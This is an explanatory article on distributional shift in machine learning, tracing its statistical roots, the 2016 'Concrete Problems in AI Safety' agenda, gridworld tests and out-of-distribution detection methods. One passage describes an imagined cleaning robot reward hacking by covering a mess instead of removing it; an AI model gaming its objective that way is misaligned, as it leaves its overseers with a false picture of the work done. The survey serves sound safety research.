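# Distributional shift research and whether robustness work counts as AI safety research

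## What distributional shift is, and how it was studied before 2016

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. It is a common reason why a model with good published results performs worse in practice. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists had studied it for decades before 2016, when an influential paper listed it among five problems in AI safety. Since then, much research on keeping models reliable under changed conditions has been called safety research, and people in the field disagree about whether it should be.

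### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers of a supervised model, which learns from examples with known answers, usually split their data at random. They fit the model to one part, the training set, and count its errors on the other, the test set. They then deploy the model on new cases whose answers nobody knows yet. The test score is a fair estimate of performance in deployment only if the new cases come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test cases. A random split makes the training and test sets resemble each other, but it doesn't ensure that either resembles data from another hospital or a later year.

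Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well a model works on X-rays from a hospital system it wasn't trained on. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.931 on unseen images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

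Much of the model's 0.931 score came from differences between the hospitals rather than from signs of disease in the lungs. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient was enough to score 0.861. A second network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. When tested within each hospital separately, the pneumonia model scored only 0.805 and 0.733. The 0.931 therefore overstated how well the model detected pneumonia at the hospitals it was trained on, and its lower score in Indiana was not a collapse in performance.

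Zech and colleagues then built artificial training sets to isolate the cause. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on test data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on data from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on data from Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the small sample is unlikely to explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

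Distributional shift can also occur when a model stays in the same hospital but the hospital changes. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. The systems were not retrained or adjusted during the study, and all four performed worse than they had in validation. The decline was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late inputs, than with changes in the patients.

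### Covariate, label and concept shift

A data source can be described as a joint distribution P(x, y), where x is the input (an X-ray) and y is the answer (pneumonia or not). This distribution can be split into P(x) and P(y|x), the chance of each answer given the input, or into P(y) and P(x|y), the chance of each input given the answer. The usual types of shift differ in which of these parts changes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the terminology so inconsistent that published definitions of covariate shift contradicted one another, and they proposed a common set of terms.

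In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Amos Storkey gives the example of a public smoking ban in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk of lung cancer associated with a given smoking habit.

In **label shift**, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model built in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still running during a January outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but the same X-ray implies a higher probability of pneumonia in January. Suppose the true rate in January is 5%, and the August model correctly gave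 an image a 10% chance of showing pneumonia. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old, about 53, so the correct probability for the same image in January is about 85%.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and answer, so the same X-ray now has a different right answer. Differences in labelling rules can cause this. The Mount Sinai labels counted an image as positive when the radiologist had explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Old examples then have the wrong labels for the new site, and using them in different proportions doesn't fix that.

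Real changes rarely fit just one of these types. Patients averaged 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH, and the hospitals differed in inputs, disease rates and labelling all at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both parts of the distribution change together, partly because they considered such cases impossible to solve. The new site usually supplies inputs without labels, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, such data cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Analysts therefore need outside knowledge of what has stayed fixed. Causal knowledge helps. Diseases cause symptoms, which makes label shift the natural assumption in diagnosis, while smoking causes cancer, which favours covariate shift in forecasting risk.

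### Importance weighting, and where it breaks down

The classic remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by how common its input is in the new setting relative to the old one. Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in the old data, q(x) its frequency in the new data, and L(x) the model's average loss on x. The loss in the new setting is the sum of q(x)L(x) over all x. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns each term into p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x), so the sum is an average over the old data with weights w(x) = q(x)/p(x). This works because covariate shift leaves L(x) unchanged for a fixed model.

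Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled patients, 900 younger and 100 older, and a model that is wrong on 5% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones. Its overall error is 7.5%. At a new hospital, half the patients are older. The weights are therefore 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for each younger patient and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each older one. The 45 errors among younger patients now count as 25, and the 30 among older patients count as 150. The total is 175 per 1,000, so the expected error at the new hospital is 17.5%. Developers can also use these weights in training to fit the model to the new hospital's mix of patients.

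The price is precision, because a hundred people now stand in for half a population. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. If the new hospital stays at half and half, the effective sample size shrinks quickly as older patients become rarer in the old data:

| Older patients among the 1,000 | Weight of each older patient | Effective sample size |
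|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 |
| 0 | undefined | none |

With ten older patients, one more mistake among them moves the estimated error by five percentage points. If there are no older patients, calculating the weight means dividing by zero, and more data from the same source won't help. Lenders have this problem because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

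A shift between two groups is an easy case. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) proved in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that, in the limit of large samples, adding features can lower the effective sample size as a share of the data but never raise it. If ten independent features each shifted as age does in the second row of the table, the share would be 0.36 to the tenth power, or one effective example in about 27,000. An X-ray has thousands of pixels, so comparing raw images in this way is hopeless unless they are first reduced to fewer features.

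Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe a softer version of importance weighting that raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With ten older patients and a power of one half, the effective sample size rises from 40 to about 600. But the older patients then make up 9% of the weighted total, when they should make up 50%, so the estimate is steadier but describes a somewhat different population. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) warns that a large effective sample size can mean that the weights are correcting too little. In its simulations of carrying trial results over to a wider population, the effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 with one set of weights as overlap weakened, but only from 899 to 644 with a cruder set.

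Importance weighting has a further limit, which matters more for modern AI. Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who introduced the method for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), showed that the weights help when the model is too simple to capture the true relation. A straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, so the weights determine where it should fit well. If the model can express the true relation, unweighted fitting is best given enough data. Large neural networks come close to this second case in one respect, because they can fit every training example and so have no errors to trade off against each other. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained networks on images and text while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as another. The weights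 made a difference early in training, but their effect faded until, for most ratios, the result was indistinguishable from unweighted training. Some forms of regularisation, which penalise extreme solutions, restored part of the effect. The best-understood tool from the older literature thus lost much of its effect on the models that came to dominate the field.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

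Papers on distributional shift pursue at least four different goals, and success at one can leave the others untouched.

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness* means performing well on data from a new source. A pneumonia model trained elsewhere is robust in this sense if it still ranks patients correctly in Indiana.

Detecting the change is a separate problem. Lipton and colleagues test a batch of new cases by comparing how often the model gives each answer now with how often it did before. If label shift is the only change, and the model's outputs carry enough information about each class, those frequencies change if and only if the true disease rate changes. *OOD detection* instead checks whether a single input, such as an image, is too unlike the training data for the model's answer to be trusted. Even a perfect detector may not improve any diagnoses, because its value depends on what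 happens after it flags a case, for instance whether a radiologist is free to take it.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still assign an 80% risk to a patient whose actual risk is 20%. In Kopanitsa's four hospital systems, calibration often drifted before the ranking got detectably worse, so a team that monitored only the ranking would have noticed the problem late.

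*Adversarial robustness* is resistance to inputs that somebody has built to cause errors. A spammer, for example, rewrites messages until they pass the filter, whereas a new hospital does not choose its patients to fool the software. Good average performance on new data is weak evidence of how a system will perform in the worst case an opponent can find. These distinctions were prompted by earlier classifiers but are still used for newer systems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and use tools, lists OOD detection, uncertainty estimation and malicious prompt filtering as separate items.

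### Research before the safety framing

Researchers had published work on all four aims before anyone presented them as AI safety. The oldest work in Storkey's account comes from economics, where James Heckman proposed a correction in 1974 for samples that systematically leave out part of the population. Shimodaira wrote his 2000 paper with sample surveys and the design of experiments in mind. Machine-learning researchers held a workshop on the subject at the 2006 NIPS conference, and that workshop led to the 2009 volume.

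The examples in that book are mostly practical and often commercial. They include a camera company that wants to sell its recognition software for other cameras, an intrusion detector built on four-year-old data, spam filters, and land-mine detection. Two of the four editors worked in Microsoft Research's Online Services and Advertising Group, though that does not establish why they took up the problem. The book also covers approaches other than reweighting. Shai Ben-David's chapter is about *domain adaptation*, the attempt to carry a model from one setting to another. The approach is to find a representation that makes the two sets of data look similar while keeping the information needed for prediction. Amir Globerson and co-authors treat deliberate attack as a game in which an opponent deletes the features whose loss would most harm the classifier's performance.

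Anomaly detection had developed largely separately, through work on detecting fraud, intrusions and failing machines. One of its standard tools, the one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around normal data without needing examples of anomalies. Arthur Gretton and co-authors link their weighting method to this tool in the same 2009 book, so the two lines of work were already connected.

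The problem and its basic mathematics were therefore already known when researchers framed it as a safety issue in 2016, but the earlier work left gaps. Much of the older work on covariate shift assumed that the developer already had a sample of the new data and wanted better average performance on it. That is not enough for a system that encounters something unfamiliar without warning and has to avoid causing harm. The older theory was also of little help with deep networks.

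The dispute over whether robustness research counts as safety research involves three questions, and people who argue about it often answer different ones. The first is whether the work makes systems safer. A pneumonia model that still works in Indiana, or that refers unfamiliar images to a doctor, clearly spares some patients harm. The second is whether the work would have been done anyway. Much of it probably would have been, since firms lose money when their spam filters and lending models fail on new data, though perhaps not all of it, or as early. The third is whether the work bears on catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of human extinction or close to it. That depends on whether the failures that could lead to such harm resemble a classifier's mistakes at a new hospital, or come from a system that stays competent in new surroundings but does something its designers never wanted.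 Someone can consistently believe that robustness research makes systems safer, that it would have been done anyway, and that it does not bear on catastrophic risk.

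## Distributional shift is named as a safety problem, 2016

In June 2016, six machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed distributional shift among the problems of AI safety. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of a machine-learning system. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory.

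"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot and sorted them by where the design goes wrong. The designers may give the robot the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (a *negative side effect*), or covers a mess instead of removing it (*reward hacking*). They may have a good objective but no practical way to check often whether the robot is meeting it, for example if checking means asking people whether each stray object is theirs (*scalable oversight*). Or the objective may be right, but the robot does harm because it has learned too little. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies (a failure of *safe exploration*), or use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (*distributional shift*).

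In this scheme, distributional shift was a failure of a system that had the right objective but an inaccurate model of its environment. A system that learned the wrong goal in training and then pursued it competently in a new environment does not fit that description well.

### Why the authors wanted a concrete agenda

Olah (2016) gave the motive in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers needed to ground it in real machine learning. He described the five problems as minor at the time but said they would matter for future systems.

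Amodei gave a longer account that August in an interview, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016). He had worked on speech recognisers that were almost as good as a person on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers, but terrible on accents or background noise. At Google, he had seen the company's photo software label Black people as gorillas, an error he attributed partly to training photos that mostly showed white people. He thought the software should have detected that the picture was unlike anything in its training data and been careful in labelling it.

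Amodei also had two complaints about the existing literature. Machine-learning researchers had studied parts of the problem, but their papers were scattered, tied to particular applications and often older than the recent advances in neural networks. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about machines smarter than humans, were thought-provoking, but Amodei wanted problems he could test. A researcher who suspects that a system has a certain flaw can build the system, look for the flaw and revise the idea, but nobody could do that with a superintelligence.

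*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was still meant to address the long-term concern. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he looked for problems with both a short-term and a long-term version. For distributional shift, the short-term version was the photo software. The long-term version involved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Developers might train an AGI in a simulation and then release it into the real world, where it accidentally breaks things.

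People who disagreed about long-term risk praised the agenda. Amodei recalled praise from Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly doubted such risks. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone and thought the problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommended the paper as a guide to the research the organisation would be most excited to fund. He was not impartial, since four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, but researchers could infer from his post that funding might be available.

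The strategy depended on lessons from present systems carrying over to much more powerful ones. A post on the blog foldl.me questioned this because the technology might change fundamentally before the long-term problems became pressing. Amodei had accepted that risk. He told Wiblin that the work could turn out to be "mostly just ML work", irrelevant to the safety of the final systems. He said he would be content with that outcome, because it would mean that nobody could have started on safety any earlier.

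### Performing well, and recognising failure

The seventh section of the paper deals with distributional shift. A developer trains a model on one distribution, p₀, with plenty of labelled data, and deploys it on another, p*, with little or none. Amodei and colleagues wanted the model to perform well on p* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human for input.

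The first half of this goal is OOD robustness. The second half, which includes OOD detection and calibration, is more clearly linked to safety. A robot that stops and calls for help in every unfamiliar room does little damage, even though it is useless there. One that copes with 95 rooms in 100 may do serious damage in the other five if it gives no warning.

Most of the paper's examples combine an error with misplaced confidence. The cleaning robot uses harsh factory chemicals in an office, or washes the pets there with soap, having never encountered a pet. A medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no doctor looks at the case. An agent running a power grid wrongly concludes that one region is short of electricity, judges an overload unlikely, and overloads the grid by sending more.

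Adding a safety check doesn't by itself solve this problem if the check is also a trained model. Suppose a second network has to confirm that the route ahead is clear before a robot moves. If the scene differs enough from its training data, the network may wrongly classify the route as clear. The check then fails silently in the unfamiliar conditions it was meant to handle.

### The proposed routes

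The paper describes several approaches and their weaknesses. One is to assume a *well-specified* model, meaning that the family of models the developer chooses from contains the true relation between input and answer. A single model is then best under both p₀ and p*, and the only remaining source of error is limited data. But the true relation is often more complicated than any model in the family. Even a family containing every possible computer program would not fully solve this, because with finite data a learner can only choose among programs up to a certain length, and the true one may be longer.

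Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. Amodei and colleagues worried that, besides being imprecise, the method relies on an assumption nobody can test without labels from the new setting. If the assumption is false, the method still produces an answer, with no sign that anything is wrong. The label shift assumption is easier to test, but methods that rely on it are more fragile when the model is wrong in other ways.

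*Partially specified* models, which come largely from econometrics, assume less. In the linear relation y = w·x + v, for example, the analyst's only assumption about the noise, v, is that it averages zero at every value of x. Suppose that each extra point on a severity scale adds two days to the average hospital stay. The same line then gives the best predictions even if the mix of mild and severe cases changes. But the relation must actually be linear. If stays level off among the sickest patients, a line fitted to mild cases will overestimate their stays. The authors doubted whether such methods could scale to the complex situations in which people use modern machine learning.

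*Unsupervised risk estimation* uses unlabelled data from the new setting to estimate how often the model is wrong, without trying to correct it. An assumption about how errors relate to each other can make this possible. Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no question, are equally accurate, do better than chance, and make their errors independently. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with accuracy a they agree at a rate of a² + (1 − a)². At the old hospital each pair agrees on 82% of cases, which implies an accuracy of 90%. At the new hospital agreement falls to 58%, which implies an accuracy of 70%.

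The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. Three networks trained on the same X-rays may all rely on the same metal token in the corner of the picture. They would then make the same mistakes and still agree, so the estimated error would be far too low. Still, the approach suits the second half of the goal, since it can work on data so strange that accurate prediction is hopeless. In that case it only needs to estimate that the error is large.

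A more practical idea was to train a model on many distributions, in the hope that if it worked on all of them, it would also work on a new one. One of the authors had seen this succeed in speech recognition. The paper advises testing such a model on data substantially different from all its training data, and adds that developers would probably still need a way to tell when an input is too novel.

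*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* grouped several of these ideas under the name *machine learning with contracts*. In software engineering, a contract states what a component guarantees and under which conditions. Most machine-learning systems have an unstated and very brittle contract, under which they are sure to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely true. A better contract would have weaker conditions. A partially specified model, for instance, requires the two distributions to match only in the respects that the model describes. Another example is *reachability analysis*, which lets a system pursue its task freely as long as a known, cautious way of acting could always bring it back to safety, so a robot helicopter may dive if it can still pull out.

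### What to do after detection, and a proposed experiment

A system that has detected a shift can ask a human what to do. But Amodei and colleagues noted that it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complex, such as a long transcript, and that in an emergency there may be no time for an answer. Methods for falling back on cautious behaviour existed, but the authors knew of nobody who had combined them with methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

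An agent able to act can also move closer to a speaker it can't make out, try a dangerous chemical reaction on a small scale first, or practise on accented speech before it has to rely on that skill. The authors thought agents at the time made little effort to do this, perhaps because researchers' environments were too simple to require it. They called the whole question exciting and mostly unexplored.

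"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a modest first experiment. Researchers would train a leading speech recogniser on a standard dataset and try to make its confidence well calibrated on other test sets, such as noisy or accented speech, without harming its performance on the original data. The system could transcribe accented speech badly, as long as its confidence reflected how bad the transcripts were.

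They added that success "would obviously have practical value". A company selling dictation software would want the same result. Amodei regarded that as an advantage. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), notes on a discussion with him, he holds that safety work should be worth doing even for someone who ignores long-term risk, because that keeps it grounded. When asked why industry would not do the work anyway, he replied that it brings more benefit in the long run than in the short run, so companies would tend to underinvest.

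### Turning shift into a test for agents

The next step was to build environments in which researchers could watch agents fail. Amodei told Wiblin that he had hoped to train an agent on one racing game in Universe, an OpenAI platform with thousands of browser games, and see how it misbehaved in another. OpenAI scaled the project back because of technical problems.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, built a set of tiny worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In the one for distributional shift, an agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which the researchers move up or down by one cell after training. They deliberately did not train the agent on many bridge positions, because a moved bridge would then have been familiar.

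An agent can pass this test in two ways. It can check where the lava is at each step and steer around it, or it can learn during training to keep as far from the lava as possible, which leaves a margin if something moves. The two agents the team tried, Rainbow and A2C, did neither. Each step costs one point, reaching the goal earns 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent that wandered safely until time ran out would score −100. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the changed world and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

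This clearly demonstrated the first half of the 2016 goal but left out the second. The agent can only move left, right, up or down, so it cannot ask for help. The scoring also did not favour caution in itself. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that in their worlds an agent that does nothing, and is therefore safe, may score lower than one that reaches its objective unsafely.

They also argued that safety researchers should probably prioritize specification over robustness. In a robustness problem, the agent's reward matches what the designers want, so the agent has an incentive to become more robust because it would collect more reward. In a *specification* problem, the reward itself is faulty, and the agent has no incentive to correct it.

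The argument is strongest for a capable agent that anticipates new conditions and prepares for them. It is weaker for the agents in the experiment, which received no reward in training for coping with a moved bridge because the bridge never moved. An agent that kept learning after deployment could correct itself, but only after falling in, which is too late if the accident is irreversible.

### The objection that accidents are not only technical

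Raji and Dobbe (2023), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the 2016 vocabulary with real incidents involving deployed systems. They found that it describes a range of failures, but that a fuller explanation has to be *sociotechnical*, including the people and organisations around the software. They re-examined safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight rather than distributional shift, but one of their cases shows how their objection applies to shift as well.

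On 18 March 2018 a test car with Uber's self-driving system killed a 49-year-old pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. Streetsblog (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it could not predict her path. Lax corporate governance, limited public oversight and an operator who was probably distracted by streaming video also contributed to the crash, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation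 Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*.

A defender of the 2016 framing can reply that it fits this crash rather well. The software failed on both halves of the goal, because it encountered a person where its design did not allow for one, and its changing labels were a warning that should have led to braking. Amodei and colleagues also never presented accidents as the whole subject, and they listed fairness, security and policy as separate topics that deserved work.

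The reply is only partly right. Human input was one of the fallbacks in the 2016 goal, and Uber had put a human in the car for that purpose. Whether a human fallback works depends on staffing, attention and management, and no statistical method can provide those. The company's engineers also chose to leave jaywalkers out of the design, so the omission was not simply bad luck in data sampling.

Dobbe later sharpened the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on system safety. In this view, reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A perfectly reliable face-recognition system can be used to persecute people. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly places robustness among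 approaches that try to solve technological problems with more technology. The aviation example, however, supports part of the 2016 agenda, because it involves a component that fails, people who notice, and a safe response they prepared in advance. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to research that only raises accuracy on new data than to research on detection and response.

### What later research took up

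Later researchers worked mostly on the parts of the agenda they could score. They developed ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, measured calibration, and built benchmarks of shifted data. The two halves of the original goal also continued as separate topics. The 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* lists "Robustness" (withstanding hazards) separately from "Monitoring" (identifying them).

Researchers gave much less attention to how an agent should act after detecting a shift, probably in part because this is harder to test. A detection benchmark needs little more than familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and a count of how often the detector distinguishes them. A test of responses needs an environment with several possible actions, each with its own downsides, and a judgement about which one was sensible. The idea of contracts, which would have specified the conditions under which users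 could trust a system, likewise never became a standard benchmark task.

*DoubleAgents* (2025), a paper on AI agents, describes an assistant that helps organise seminars and checks whether the user's existing policies cover each incoming message. If a speaker asks to present by video and no policy covers that, the assistant asks the user a specific question and saves the answer as a new policy. This addresses the 2016 worry about what to ask, although the assistant detects gaps in written rules rather than statistical differences from its training data.

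*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how agents plan to deal with failures in settings such as patient registration at an emergency department. Its measure of recovery gives an agent credit for taking the patient's name verbally and storing the record locally, because registration can then continue. An agent that only reassures the patient, waits or passes the problem to a human gets no credit.

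## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, from 2016

Four months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple way to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and a set of tests for it, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They invited other researchers to beat their method, and many tried. The resulting literature is the most direct continuation of the second half of the 2016 goal, recognising when a model is performing badly.

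### How researchers score a detector

An OOD detector scores how familiar each input looks and accepts those that score above a threshold. To test a detector, researchers usually train a classifier on one dataset, show it new images from that dataset mixed with images from another, and check how well the scores separate the two groups. Raising the threshold catches more OOD images but also flags more familiar ones.

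The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. Zech and colleagues used it for their pneumonia model. Here it is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three familiar images score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two OOD images score 0.80 and 0.50. Of the six pairs of one familiar and one OOD image, only one is in the wrong order (0.70 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

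Many papers also report a miss rate, which is the share of OOD inputs that pass at the threshold where 95% of familiar inputs pass.

Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are, but their rarity matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is OOD. In 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel knew of this problem and added a measure that reflects the mix of inputs. But two-thirds of the images in their main photograph test were OOD, a far higher share than in a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs.

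### The softmax baseline

An image classifier produces one number for each class, called a *logit*. A function called *softmax* converts the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If one image has logits of 4, 1 and 0, these become 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the first class gets a probability of 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. If a second image has logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets only 0.67. The baseline uses the largest probability as the familiarity score, so with a threshold of 0.8 it would accept the first image and flag the second. The baseline needs no extra training because the classifier already computes these probabilities.

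Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. When they tested it on a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and scenes from another collection, the baseline distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.95. The probabilities for unfamiliar images were still far too high. The network gave its chosen class an average probability of 72% on the scenes, and a classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91% on random noise. Detection worked because the networks usually gave familiar images even higher probabilities.

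The baseline did worse when the new data resembled the training data. When it was applied to a program that labelled parts of speech and was trained on Wall Street Journal articles, it detected tweets with an AUROC of 0.80 but weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

One of their speech experiments also exposed an ambiguity in the task, which could mean detecting unfamiliar inputs or detecting likely errors. Background noise barely affected one recogniser, raising its error rate from 29.7% to 30.4%. The softmax baseline distinguished noisy recordings from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.80 over eight kinds of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel then added a component trained to tell clean recordings from artificially distorted ones, and the average rose to 0.98. They counted this as an improvement, which it was for detecting OOD inputs. But a user who wants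 to know when the transcript is wrong would get many alarms about recordings that the recogniser handled almost as well as clean ones.

The paper was influential in large part because it let anyone with a trained classifier and a second set of images run an experiment. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and turned existing datasets into tests, whereas earlier work on deep classifiers had often used low-quality or proprietary data.

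Hendrycks and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* twice in their introduction, once on classifiers that fail silently and once for the statement that estimating a model's errors "is of great concern to AI Safety". They also gave a reason any company would recognise, which is that classifiers' silent failures "can limit their adoption or cause serious accidents".

### What later methods changed

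The largest softmax probability leaves out much of the information inside a classifier. Four well-known methods use some of that information or train the classifier differently.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced **ODIN**, which addresses the way softmax probabilities bunch up near 1. For example, an image with logits of 10, 0 and 0 and another with logits of 20, 0 and 0 get top probabilities that differ by less than 0.0001. ODIN first divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, which can be as high as 1,000. With N classes and such a large T, the top probability is almost exactly (1/N) × [1 + (largest logit − average logit)/T]. The score then depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average, which is 6.7 for the first image and 13.3 for the second.

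ODIN's other step shifts each pixel slightly in whichever direction would raise the top probability. This tends to raise the top probability more for familiar images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped images from another collection, the miss rate fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

**Mahalanobis distance** uses the classifier's features, the list of numbers that an inner layer computes from an image. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average features μ of each class and a matrix Σ describing how features vary around those averages. The squared distance of an image with features f from a class is (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), and the score uses the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the variation makes the same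 gap count for more in a feature that varies less. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a gap of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers and slightly changed the pixels. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their method detected 90.9% of images from LSUN, a set of scenes, while ODIN detected 45.6%. In a different test, with house numbers as the OOD images, the full method detected 96.4% and ODIN detected 86.6%, but distance without these two additions detected only 54.5%.

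These figures also depended on advance knowledge of the test. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN with 1,000 images from each OOD dataset it would later be tested on, though they reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. Lee and colleagues did the same in their main comparison, then repeated it after tuning instead on deliberately altered images of the training type. The share of LSUN images detected fell from 90.9% to 56.6% for their method and from 45.6% to 31.6% for ODIN. Both still beat the softmax baseline's 18.8%, but a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will appear should expect results closer to the lower figures.

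**Outlier exposure** changes how the classifier is trained. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) also trained a classifier on a large, varied collection of extra images and penalised it for favouring any class on them. With ten classes, the ideal output on an extra image is a probability of 0.1 for each class. For the CIFAR networks, they removed every extra image that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets, so that the collection did not overlap with the OOD test sets.

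They set the threshold the other way round, to catch 95% of OOD images, and counted false alarms on familiar ones. For CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The benefit extended to images quite unlike the outliers used in training. A house-number classifier that had seen only natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. Variety among the outliers was important, and adding random noise to familiar images did not work as a substitute.

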